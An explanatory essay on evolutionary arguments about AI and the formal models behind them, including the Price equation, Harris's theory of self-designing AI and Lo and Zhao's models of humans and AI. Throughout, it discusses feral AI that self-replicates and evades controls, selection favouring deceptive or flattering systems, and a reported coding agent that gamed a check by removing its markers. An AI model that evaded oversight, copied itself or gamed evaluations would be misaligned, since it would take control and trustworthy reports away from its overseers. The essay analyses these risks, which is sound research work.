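In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built a formal model of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted any such model to include that people, at least early on, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

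He also wanted it to include contracts like those employers use for workers they cannot watch. For example, a farmer who rents a field for a fixed sum keeps all the gains from extra effort, so one who does not mind risk will work as hard as the landowner could want. The comparison with AI works only if the AI wants something that people can grant or withhold. Formal models of humans and AI now exist, including Lo and Zhao's.

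Behaviour can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without selfish motives. Parents who love their children for the children's sake still spread their genes by looking after them. A childminder who works only for money helps other people's children grow up, and may have fewer of their own as a result. If people keep and copy AI systems that seem to care about them, real concern for people could raise an AI's fitness. Hendrycks therefore moves too quickly from selfish behaviour to the conclusion that AI agents would have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

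He could answer that an AI which only pretends to care has more options, because it can behave well except when nobody is watching. But such an AI has to understand its situation, wait for an opportunity and deceive people. A selfish system that cannot yet do all this is likely to reveal its selfishness, and people can then stop copying it.

### How Darwinian AI development is

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that we can infer from this what traits will result. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a way in which a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection.

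Natural selection needs copying that is accurate enough to preserve useful traits but makes enough errors to produce new ones. Animal and plant cells make at most about one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy, and sex adds variety by mixing the parents' genes. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and most computer viruses never mutate, so the differences among AI systems have to come mainly from redesign and retraining.

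Evolution also depends on how smooth the fitness landscape is. A population can improve in small steps if similar designs have similar fitness, but better designs may be out of reach if small changes are often ruinous. Engineers can get around this by replacing a whole design at once, so AI development may proceed in leaps that would be impossible under blind selection.

Reproductive specialisation is the division between the cells that produce offspring and the rest of the body. The division is sharp in most animals but not in slime moulds. AI agents are a mixed case, because what an agent learns during a task may disappear when the task ends or go into the training data for the next model.

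Populations also differ in how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck or position. Internet Explorer had an advantage because Microsoft stopped users from removing it. An AI model might spread in the same way if it came with a popular phone, and its fitness would then depend less on its capability.

Boudry and Friederich also consider where individuals get their traits. Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, so their lineages branch like a tree. Companies borrow ideas from one another, especially when developers release their models openly, so AI lineages mix. This too can weaken the link between capability and fitness, because if rivals can copy an improvement within months, the improvement spreads but the lineage that produced it gains little.

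Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension, and it can affect both which variants people make and which ones they keep. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but Boudry and Friederich think it is crucial for predicting traits. For example, knowing who bred a puppy's ancestors, and for what purpose, helps predict whether it will grow up to bite.

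### Domestication and its limits

Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for gentleness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack them. This severe selection has not made dogs selfish. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in a similar position, because developers will try to weed out those that seem deceitful or hungry for power. They define domestication by who controls reproduction, so a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Some breeders selected fighting dogs for aggression, and an army could do the same with AI.

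Fierce competition does not always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators punish carelessness. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This pressure may be weaker for AI systems, because plane crashes are widely reported but a user may never find out that an AI system's answer was dishonest.

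Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors because it has many more uses and its inner workings are opaque. But they point out that breeders worked successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The results could still surprise the breeders. Potato breeders, for example, sometimes produced poisonous plants.

When Boudry and Friederich wrote, they could say that GPT-4 was not bringing about its own successor. AI systems such as Claude now lead some of the work of developing their successors, but people still decide which models to release. On Boudry and Friederich's definition, that control keeps a population domesticated.

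A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. This is a good answer to scenarios that involve deliberate scheming, but Hendrycks also describes a simpler mechanism. People reward an AI for saying what they believe to be true, so when they are wrong, they reward falsehoods. This can train a model to flatter people even if it has no aims of its own.

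Feral AI systems would copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources such as computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, after many generations, such systems might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off, which would be a grave danger to human societies.

They doubt, however, that losing human control would necessarily lead to blind selection, since superintelligent systems could plan their own evolution. That is plausible if one system is in charge. But if many rival systems each design their own successors, the systems whose plans produce the most copies will still become more common, and no single system can prevent this.

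Biologists disagree about how to define domestication. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the usual assumption that domestic species are those under human control, because such species arose from a wider range of relationships with people. Domestication is also not always permanent. Maize cannot survive without farmers, but *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants go feral, describes others that have escaped and established themselves in the wild. AI's dependence on people may not be permanent either.

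### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral AI. Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario, even among very simple systems. In Tierra, an early digital world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved that saved computation by exploiting the programs around them.

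They also argue that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite having no intelligence. An efficient self-copier could also harm people just by using resources they need. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the paper's example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. In such cases, the damage results from the population's fitness and depends little on its capability.

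Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farmer, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system to escape. Imperfect controls would increase the risk by favouring whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a control destroys 99.9% of a million copies, and the thousand survivors escaped because of a trait they pass on, they can found a population that the same control barely affects.

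AI could also evolve faster than bacteria, because it can pass on what it learns and borrow useful code. Müller and colleagues therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. They think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the case at greater length. Müller and colleagues had pointed out that many different people copy and modify openly available models, so nobody has central control. Boudry answers that thousands of independent farmers bred medieval crops, and that having a variety of breeders makes it less likely that every lineage will develop the same bad trait. This is reassuring only if the breeders' tastes vary. If most users enjoy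 flattery, they could produce flattering models in every lineage without coordinating.

Boudry also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. He notes that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. His other example is chess programs, which have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This example is less convincing because playing chess requires no understanding of the people who run the program, and selection for general ability might have a different result.

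Even if some AI systems went feral, Boudry would expect a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits that humans are an exception, since they wiped out many large animals, but those animals had no intelligent allies. His argument therefore depends on the docile systems being capable enough to keep up with the feral ones.

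In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay action when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They also argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. For instance, if a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. If the model did a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times daily. They also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They do not attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it could open the way to the ecosystem scenario.

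In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID-19 itself caused far more of them. He also denies that language models truly deceive anyone, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether its deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively and so select against the behaviour. If companies act on the deception they detect, a model's influence on its successors depends partly on whether they detect its deception.

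The two sides agree that AI systems should not replicate freely in the wild, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing systems that could. What they dispute is how near that danger is, and a letter published in PNAS on 10 July proposes a way to find out. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would assess five properties:

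- whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or retraining itself;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or the ability to evade controls;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

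Developers would keep records of descent and could not release a system able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. A highly capable system might have few of these properties, and a fairly weak one might have all of them. Rana and Singh do not say how much persistence or variation would be too much, so regulators would still have to set some of the thresholds.

### What each scenario rewards

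In the breeder scenario, selection favours traits that the people choosing can perceive and will pay for, including capability but also obedience, low cost and agreeable answers. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to expect agreeable tools rather than power-hungry ones. Living things must maintain themselves or die, so natural selection gave them inner preferences that help them avoid danger. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Language models do not maintain themselves, so Heylighen concludes, much as Estep does, that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate.

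If training on human ratings gives a model anything like an animal's distaste for bitter berries, it will probably be an aversion to answers that people dislike. A model can avoid such answers by being useful or by flattering users, who often cannot tell the difference. If, for example, users recognise the better of two answers a fifth of the time and otherwise choose the one that agrees with them, capability decides only one comparison in five. Greater capability will therefore raise a model's fitness most in work that people can check, such as computer code, which either runs or fails.

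The absence of inner drives is less reassuring in the ecosystem scenario, because something without drives can still spread, as the rabies virus does. Selection there favours systems that obtain hardware, copy themselves and avoid removal, and greater capability helps only if its benefits outweigh the extra computing resources it requires. Suppose a large model needs eight chips per copy and a small one needs one, and each copy of the large model acquires new chips four times as fast. The large model then spreads half as fast for every chip it occupies, so selection favours the small model even though it is less capable.

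Capability would still be decisive if the small model could not copy itself, or if defenders found and deleted every simple copy. The docile AI hunters that Boudry hopes for could therefore select for more capable AI systems. They might equally select for copies that are small and hard to notice, just as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without becoming more intelligent.

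## Mathematical models of competition among AI lineages

Tyler Cowen wanted to see the argument from natural selection as a formal model, and biologists have had a basic tool for building one since the early 1970s. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it to introduce a theory of AI systems that design their own successors:

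Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + E(*z′* − *z*)

Here *z* is the trait, *f* is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The last term is the average difference in *z* between offspring and parent, counting each parent once for every copy it leaves.

If the trait is capability, the first term means that selection raises average capability only if capability covaries with fitness. The second term means that changes made during copying or redesign can add to that gain or undo it.

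Suppose three AI lineages are equally common and have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, so that the average is 2. The result depends on how many copies each one leaves:

| Copies left by lineages 1, 2 and 3 | Average capability afterwards | Average fitness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2.33 |

In the third row the middling lineage takes over two-thirds of the population, yet average capability stays the same because the covariance is zero.

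The table assumes exact copying. If more capable systems spread more, as in the first row, but owners compress every copy to make it cheaper to run and each copy loses half a point of capability, the average falls to 1.83. If more capable systems spread less, as in the last row, but engineers add a full point to every copy, the average rises to 2.67. A steady rise in the capability of AI systems is therefore no evidence that the more capable ones are fitter, because redesign alone could produce it. Evidence of fitness has to come from comparing how far rival systems spread over the same period. Even a positive covariance between capability and spread would not show that capability causes the spread, since capable lineages might spread because richer firms own them.

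The geneticist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself. Without mutation, offspring have the same fitness as their parents, so the second term disappears. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which leaves:

Δ*f̄* = Var(*f*)/*f̄*

A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. In the first row of the table, it rises from 2 to 2.33, then to 2.57. It approaches 3, the fitness of the best lineage present at the start, and selection alone can't raise it further.

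The theorem does not guarantee progress. Average fitness rises as much in the last row of the table as in the first, but average capability falls in the last row. A population can also shrink while its average fitness rises, if that average stays below one.

### Survival of the flattest

When mutation is frequent, even the fittest lineage can lose. If small changes to its design sharply reduce fitness, most of its many offspring will be much less fit than their parent. A lineage whose design tolerates such changes can overtake it despite leaving fewer offspring, because most of those offspring do nearly as well as their parent.

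Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population around a single peak, when both the peak and the copying errors follow a bell curve:

λ = *f*max × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(*d*/2)

The population multiplies by λ in each generation. Here, *f*max is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of features that can vary, and ν is the variance of the copying errors divided by the squared width of the peak. Mutation spreads the population out and selection pulls it back toward the peak, until its spread is constant. The factor in square brackets is the amount by which that spread scales down λ.

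With two features, a peak of height 10 with ν = 1 gives growth of about 3.82, and a peak of height 5 with ν = 0.01 gives about 4.52. The lower, broader peak wins, and after ten generations its population has grown over five times as much. The number of features matters a great deal:

| Features that vary | Growth on the tall, narrow peak | Growth on the low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 4.76 |
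| 2 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 3.03 |

The population on the taller peak wins when there is one feature, but with ten it loses more than 90% of its members in every generation, even though its best individuals would leave twice as many offspring as the best on the other peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the basic prediction.

Computers copy an AI model's weights almost perfectly, so ν is close to zero and the penalty nearly disappears. But users often change the instructions, tools or training of the copies they run. A model that performs very well in one exact configuration and badly in most others could then lose to a weaker model that tolerates such changes. Harris does not extend the formula to AI systems that design their successors, because it assumes that mutations are random and equally likely to go in either direction, and the changes these systems make are neither.

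### AI systems that design their successors

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces the map with a tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the programs it might design. The tree has no end, because the number of possible programs that fit in a single terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing. Evolution in this model never returns to an earlier program, whereas a mutation in DNA can reverse a previous one.

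The model's two main parts are a set of design probabilities and a fitness function. The design probabilities give the chance that each program, when run, designs each possible successor. People do not control these, since a program does whatever its code makes it do. The fitness function is the amount of computing power that people give to each program's descendants. They might base it on how well the program does a set job, or on their own judgement after talking to it. This is a breeder scenario in which people only choose which programs to keep, and the programs design their own successors.

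A quantity that Harris calls the lineage exponent determines the long-run outcome. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation over an indefinitely long future.

Suppose program A leaves eight copies but all its descendants leave one each, while program B leaves one copy but all its descendants leave two each. After four generations both lineages have eight members. After ten, A's lineage still has eight and B's has 512. A is eight times as fit as B at the start, but its lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

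The model separates the ability to do what users pay for from the ability to design good successors, a distinction that the argument from decisive advantage tends to blur. A system might be the best at everything its users pay for, yet its lineage could still do poorly if it designs bad successors. The two abilities may well go together in practice, since designing AI systems is itself demanding work, but the model doesn't require this.

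A program's descendants cannot have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its exponent already counts its most successful descendants. Harris illustrates the result with a tree in which every program has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit, and each change in fitness is half the size of the one before. The first program has fitness 1, and the best line of descent approaches 2. A line whose first step goes down to 0.5 can approach only 1, even if every later step goes up. Any program with even one downward step in its ancestry therefore belongs to a lineage whose share tends to zero.

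### Why fitness can fall, and what stops it

In Harris's model, self-designing systems do not necessarily get fitter over time. If each program has exactly one possible successor, the tree of programs has no branches, and fitness could run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Selection cannot counter this decline because there is only ever one kind of program to choose from. In the Price equation, the covariance is zero in every generation and all the change comes from redesign.

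Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI system to design a worse successor, but points out that a temporary drop in fitness could be a necessary step towards later success. A system could also misjudge its own design or run into a problem it cannot solve.

One safeguard is to keep old versions running. Harris calls a program "locked" if it produces only copies of itself, all with the same fitness. His η-locking condition requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. Suppose η is 5% and 1,000 programs with fitness 2 leave 2,000 offspring. Of these, 100 are locked copies, and the other 1,900 are failed redesigns that, like all their descendants, have fitness 1. Ten generations later, there are still 1,900 failures, but the locked copies have multiplied to 102,400 and make up 98% of the population.

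The same thing happens each time a fitter program appears, because its locked copies outgrow all earlier programs. Harris proves that if program fitness has an upper limit, average fitness under η-locking converges to that limit and nearly all programs end up close to it.

A weaker condition does not guarantee this. If every program has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth is at least η times the maximum fitness. With η at 20% and a maximum of 10, the population would at least double in an average generation, but average fitness could keep fluctuating forever.

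Without an upper limit on fitness, a new program can be so fit that its offspring dominate the population, even if most of them are useless. With η at 5%, programs of zero fitness could then repeatedly make up almost 95% of the population while average fitness grew without bound. So even if the leading models kept improving, most of the population could still be failures.

AI developers already do something similar to locking when they keep the weights of old models. But the theorem requires locked copies to keep receiving computing power in proportion to their fitness, and a stored file receives none unless somebody runs it. The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly locked copies would spread. With a 1% advantage per generation, they would need about 700 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half the population.

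### Selection for capability and deception together

Even when fitness rises to its maximum, capability rises with it only to the extent that people reward capability. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two parts evolve independently, so deceptive programs are as good as honest ones at designing capable successors. Each part converges to its maximum under η-locking and limited fitness.

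For example, suppose usefulness can contribute up to 3 to a program's fitness and deception up to 1. The best honest program has a fitness of 3, and an equally useful deceptive one has a fitness of 4. If they start in equal numbers, the deceptive program outnumbers the honest one by about 18 to 1 after ten generations. The honest program cannot make up the difference by becoming more useful, because it is already as useful as a program can be.

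In this model, capability and fitness are positively linked, as the argument for capable successors requires, but the result is still bad for the people doing the selecting. This conclusion depends on deception having no disadvantage for the AI systems. If deceiving took computing power away from useful work, or if evaluators sometimes caught it and cut off the deceptive systems, selection might lead to less deception.

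Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, which leave no human evaluator to deceive, but he concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reports that one coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a check for invented tool use by removing the markers that the check relied on. Replacing a human evaluator with an automatic test also removes someone who might notice such a trick.

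If the harm from one bad program is unlimited in Harris's model, the expected benefit to people can collapse even as nearly the whole population of programs approaches maximum fitness.

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its AI systems do not communicate, form coalitions or adapt their designs to what rivals and people do. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of old ones, though in practice a failing lineage could recover by copying a successful one. People's choices affect the model only through a fixed fitness function, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, human responses to AI behaviour change how fast AI reproduces.

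### When intelligence is worth its cost

Harris's programs get their fitness from outside. In an older paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) examine where the advantage of intelligence comes from and how large it has to be. They start with creatures that have no intelligence. Each one makes a single choice in its life, whether to nest in a valley or on a plateau. On sunny days, which are three in four, a nest in the valley produces three offspring and a nest on the plateau produces none. When it rains, the valley floods and the results are reversed.

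An individual has the most offspring on average, 2.25, if it chooses the valley. But the weather is the same for everyone, so a line that always chooses the valley dies out the first time it rains. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, such a line grew from 10 members to almost 16 million in 13 generations and died out in the 14th. A line whose members chose the valley 75% of the time had only about 31,000 members after 13 generations, but 174 million after 25. That run was lucky, since the line's long-run growth rate of 71% per generation would have produced about 6.6 million. No other fixed mixture of choices has a higher long-run growth rate.

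If each nest had its own weather, the result would be the opposite. At least some nests would succeed each time, and the line that always chose the valley would grow fastest. The policy that looks smarter for each individual is therefore also fitter when risks are independent, but it can be fatal when everyone shares them. Identical copies of an AI model are exposed to this kind of shared risk. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same framework to AI agents that must choose between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and finds that uniformity is a problem whichever option the copies all choose.

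Mixing strategies is better than using one only if the bad outcomes are severe enough. If the wrong choice left one offspring instead of none, always choosing the valley would be the best policy even under shared weather. A lineage of identical AI systems could likewise rely on a single strategy if a failure destroyed some of its copies but never all of them.

Brennan and Lo define intelligence as any behaviour that correlates positively with reproductive success. By that definition, intelligence always raises fitness unless it has drawbacks. They add those drawbacks, such as the energy an animal uses for memory and planning. Selection then favours more intelligence only until a further increase would reduce the number of offspring. If the drawbacks differ between environments, several levels of intelligence can persist side by side.

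In the nesting example, a creature that could forecast the weather perfectly would leave three offspring every time, so its line would triple in each generation. When all nests share the same weather, the best line without forecasts grows by a factor of 1.71, so the forecaster could give up as much as 43% of its offspring in exchange for its forecasts and still keep pace. If each nest had its own weather, that factor would be 2.25, and the forecaster could give up only 25%. For AI, forecasting would mainly require more computing power. A forecasting model that needed twice as many chips per copy would leave 1.5 copies instead of three, and under shared weather its line would grow more slowly than that of a model that chose at random in the right proportions.

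If every member of a lineage follows a forecast that is right 90% of the time, the lineage has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 generations, because the first wrong forecast kills everyone. If its members instead follow the forecast 90% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, the lineage grows by a factor of about 2.17. In this model, good judgement raises a lineage's fitness only if its members do not all rely on it in the same way.

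Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, break the advantage of intelligence into parts. Let *q* be the probability of choosing the valley, given what an individual knows, and *r* the valley's relative advantage in offspring. When that advantage is fairly small, long-run growth is approximately:

E(*q*)E(*r*) + Cov(*q*, *r*) − ½E(*q*²*r*²) + a constant

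A lineage gains by choosing the option that is better on average, by choosing it at the right times, and by avoiding large swings. The benefit of good timing is a covariance like the one in the Price equation, but it links choices to outcomes within one lineage instead of comparing several. It also shows when intelligence is useless. If each day's weather is independent of earlier weather, even a perfect memory of past weather cannot make the covariance positive. Lo and Zhang note that learning from the past brings no benefit in such an environment, so a creature that used resources for memory would be less fit than one without it.

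*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, which models the early evolution of human intelligence, also reaches a limit in its final phase, when the fitness penalty of large brains stops learning ability and brain capacity from increasing further. Cheaper computing could make this kind of limit much higher for AI than for animals, but would not remove it, since less capable rivals would also become cheaper to run.

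### How fast a lineage adapts

All these comparisons assume an environment whose odds stay the same. When the odds change, the speed at which a lineage adapts becomes part of its fitness. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses Brennan and Lo's framework to compare three ways of catching up after a change:

- Darwinian: behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only as better-suited lineages spread.
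- Lamarckian: individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned.
- Agent-directed: the system also produces several variants of itself in each generation, and an evaluator picks the best one for further learning.

In the main example, the best rate of choosing one of two options rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. The rest behave in the old way, so their lines grow about 8% more slowly per generation. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each time. A variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, before learning begins. The table gives the average number of generations until all but a small part of the lost growth is recovered.

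| Lost growth remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian selection is slow here mostly because the new behaviour starts out rare. With an advantage of about 8% per generation, the better-suited lineage needs around 114 generations just to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the new behaviour were absent at the start, selection alone would never produce it, because the model contains no mutation, but learning still would.

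Lamarckian adaptation is faster in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation, which is also the amount by which the old behaviour slows growth. When learning closes only 1%, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one. Extra variants bring diminishing returns. Going from one variant to ten saves 2.3 generations at the 1% threshold, and adding ten more saves only about 0.2.

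Faster adaptation can prevent one lineage from displacing another, which the argument for capable successors overlooks. Under Darwinian evolution, the lineage that was right from the start ends up with nearly the whole population. In the Lamarckian case, its rivals learn so quickly that its advantage soon disappears, and its share typically rises from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000. A lead in capability therefore increases a lineage's share only if the lead lasts long enough for selection to act on it.

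These figures depend on assumed rates of learning and search. The model also assumes that every attempt at improvement moves in the right direction. It keeps the rates fixed, so a system never gets better at improving itself. If it did, the leader's advantage could grow faster than its rivals could learn.

The evaluator may also aim at the wrong target. The agent-directed lineage then approaches that target just as quickly, and sooner still if it produces more variants, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection still favours the lineage with the right behaviour, but the correction can be extremely slow when the error is small. If the evaluator in the example above aimed at 55% instead of 60%, the correct lineage would have an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation and would need around 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

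## Mathematical models of humans and AI evolving together

In Harris's model, people's rules of selection stay fixed. By contrast, in Lo and Zhao's model, AI behaviour changes the number of humans, and human responses change how fast AI lineages reproduce.

Success in their model means long-run growth, which depends on the geometric mean of a lineage's growth factors rather than their ordinary average. A lineage that multiplies by 4 one year and by 0.1 the next has an ordinary average of 2.05, but over the two years it shrinks to 0.4 times its original size, a factor of about 0.63 (√0.4) per year. A steadier lineage that alternates between 1.5 and 1 has an ordinary average of only 1.25, but it grows by a factor of about 1.22 (√1.5) per year. After ten years, the volatile lineage has 1% of its original numbers, and the steady one has grown more than sevenfold. As with the weather in Brennan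 and Lo's nesting example, bad years do this much damage only when they hit the whole lineage at once.

### Helping people as insurance against shared shocks

Lo and Zhao count the AI population in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, so a large model counts as several. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and a human generation spans 25 to 120 of these cycles. An aligned instance uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances. Lineages differ in their share of aligned instances, and selection acts on that share.

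In each generation there is a probability *p* of a shared shock, after which instances need restoring. People restore each aligned instance with probability *s* and each self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward help. Human restoration gives an instance *H* offspring, and the lineage's own restoration gives it *A*. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* offspring. If people offer nothing except restoration, the average numbers of offspring are:

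| Behaviour | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m* |

Helping reduces a lineage's offspring in every normal generation and benefits the lineage only after a shock. Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations, helping reduces offspring by 10%, *m* is 2 and *H* is 1. Suppose also that people judge perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself.

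| Share of instances that help | Offspring in a normal generation | Offspring after a shock | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | dies out |
| 5% | 1.99 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 1.96 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.78 |

The lineage that never helps has the most offspring on average, but the first shock kills it. The best share is 20%, which equals *p*/*c*. Restoration alone cannot raise this share unless shocks become more frequent or helping reduces the number of offspring by less.

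This result holds however much people gain from the help. An AI lineage that cured a disease would leave people better able to maintain every AI system, including its rivals, but it alone would have spent resources on the cure. Selection favours helping people only if they treat the lineages that help them better than the others.

People could also reward helpers in normal generations, for example with money or hardware. If the extra reward an aligned instance can expect makes up for the offspring it loses by helping, selection favours lineages whose instances all help. With 90% accuracy and a 10% loss of offspring from helping, the reward would have to be worth at least 12.5% of a self-directed instance's normal offspring. This holds even for a lineage that can restore itself, so the model's more pessimistic conclusions depend on people having little to offer besides repairs. But because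 the required reward is a percentage of what an instance can produce anyway, it has to grow as AI systems become more productive.

### How accurate people must be, and how much AI must need them

Without such rewards, the share of help that selection favours is:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1)

If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. The value of help as insurance is *p*/*c*. People reduce that value when they restore instances that did not help, and a lineage reduces it when it can restore itself. With the same shocks and costs as before, the formula gives these shares:

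| Human accuracy | Lineage cannot restore itself | Own capacity is 10% of human capacity | Own capacity is 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people judge with less than about 85.5% accuracy, selection favours AI lineages that don't help them, even when those lineages depend on people completely. Once a lineage's own capacity passes about 20% of human capacity, selection favours not helping, however accurately people judge. An AI lineage could therefore stop helping long before it could do without people.

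These figures assume that instances of the same lineage act independently, so some help and others do not. But copies of one model may well all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao also work out the opposite extreme, where all instances in a lineage act alike in each generation. Selection then favours either all of them helping or none. In the example, such a lineage would help only if people judged with at least 99.4% accuracy, and once its own capacity passed 0.6% of human capacity, it would not help even if people judged perfectly.

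A lineage can also use resources to repair itself. Selection favours either self-repair or helping, whichever brings the lineage more restoration per unit of resources, and not a mixture of the two. Helping therefore persists while self-repair technology is poor, then disappears abruptly once self-repair yields more.

Even without such investment, a growing AI population can make human repairs scarce. Suppose people can repair a fixed number of instances after each shock, and a lineage's own repair capacity starts at 1% of the human capacity available per instance. If the AI population grows about twentyfold, the ratio reaches 20% and human help disappears. The loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human repairs. If it can't, help may return after shocks reduce AI numbers. Whether repairs become scarce depends on the type of repair. Technicians who replace burnt-out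 chips can serve only a limited number of machines, but a software patch can restore any number of copies.

### When people stop rewarding help

Judging AI behaviour takes effort, and people who make no effort can still benefit when others do it. Lo and Zhao therefore divide humans into those who try to support aligned instances and those who support instances at random. In the running example, if the first group never made mistakes, it would have to be at least 71% of the population before selection favoured any help.

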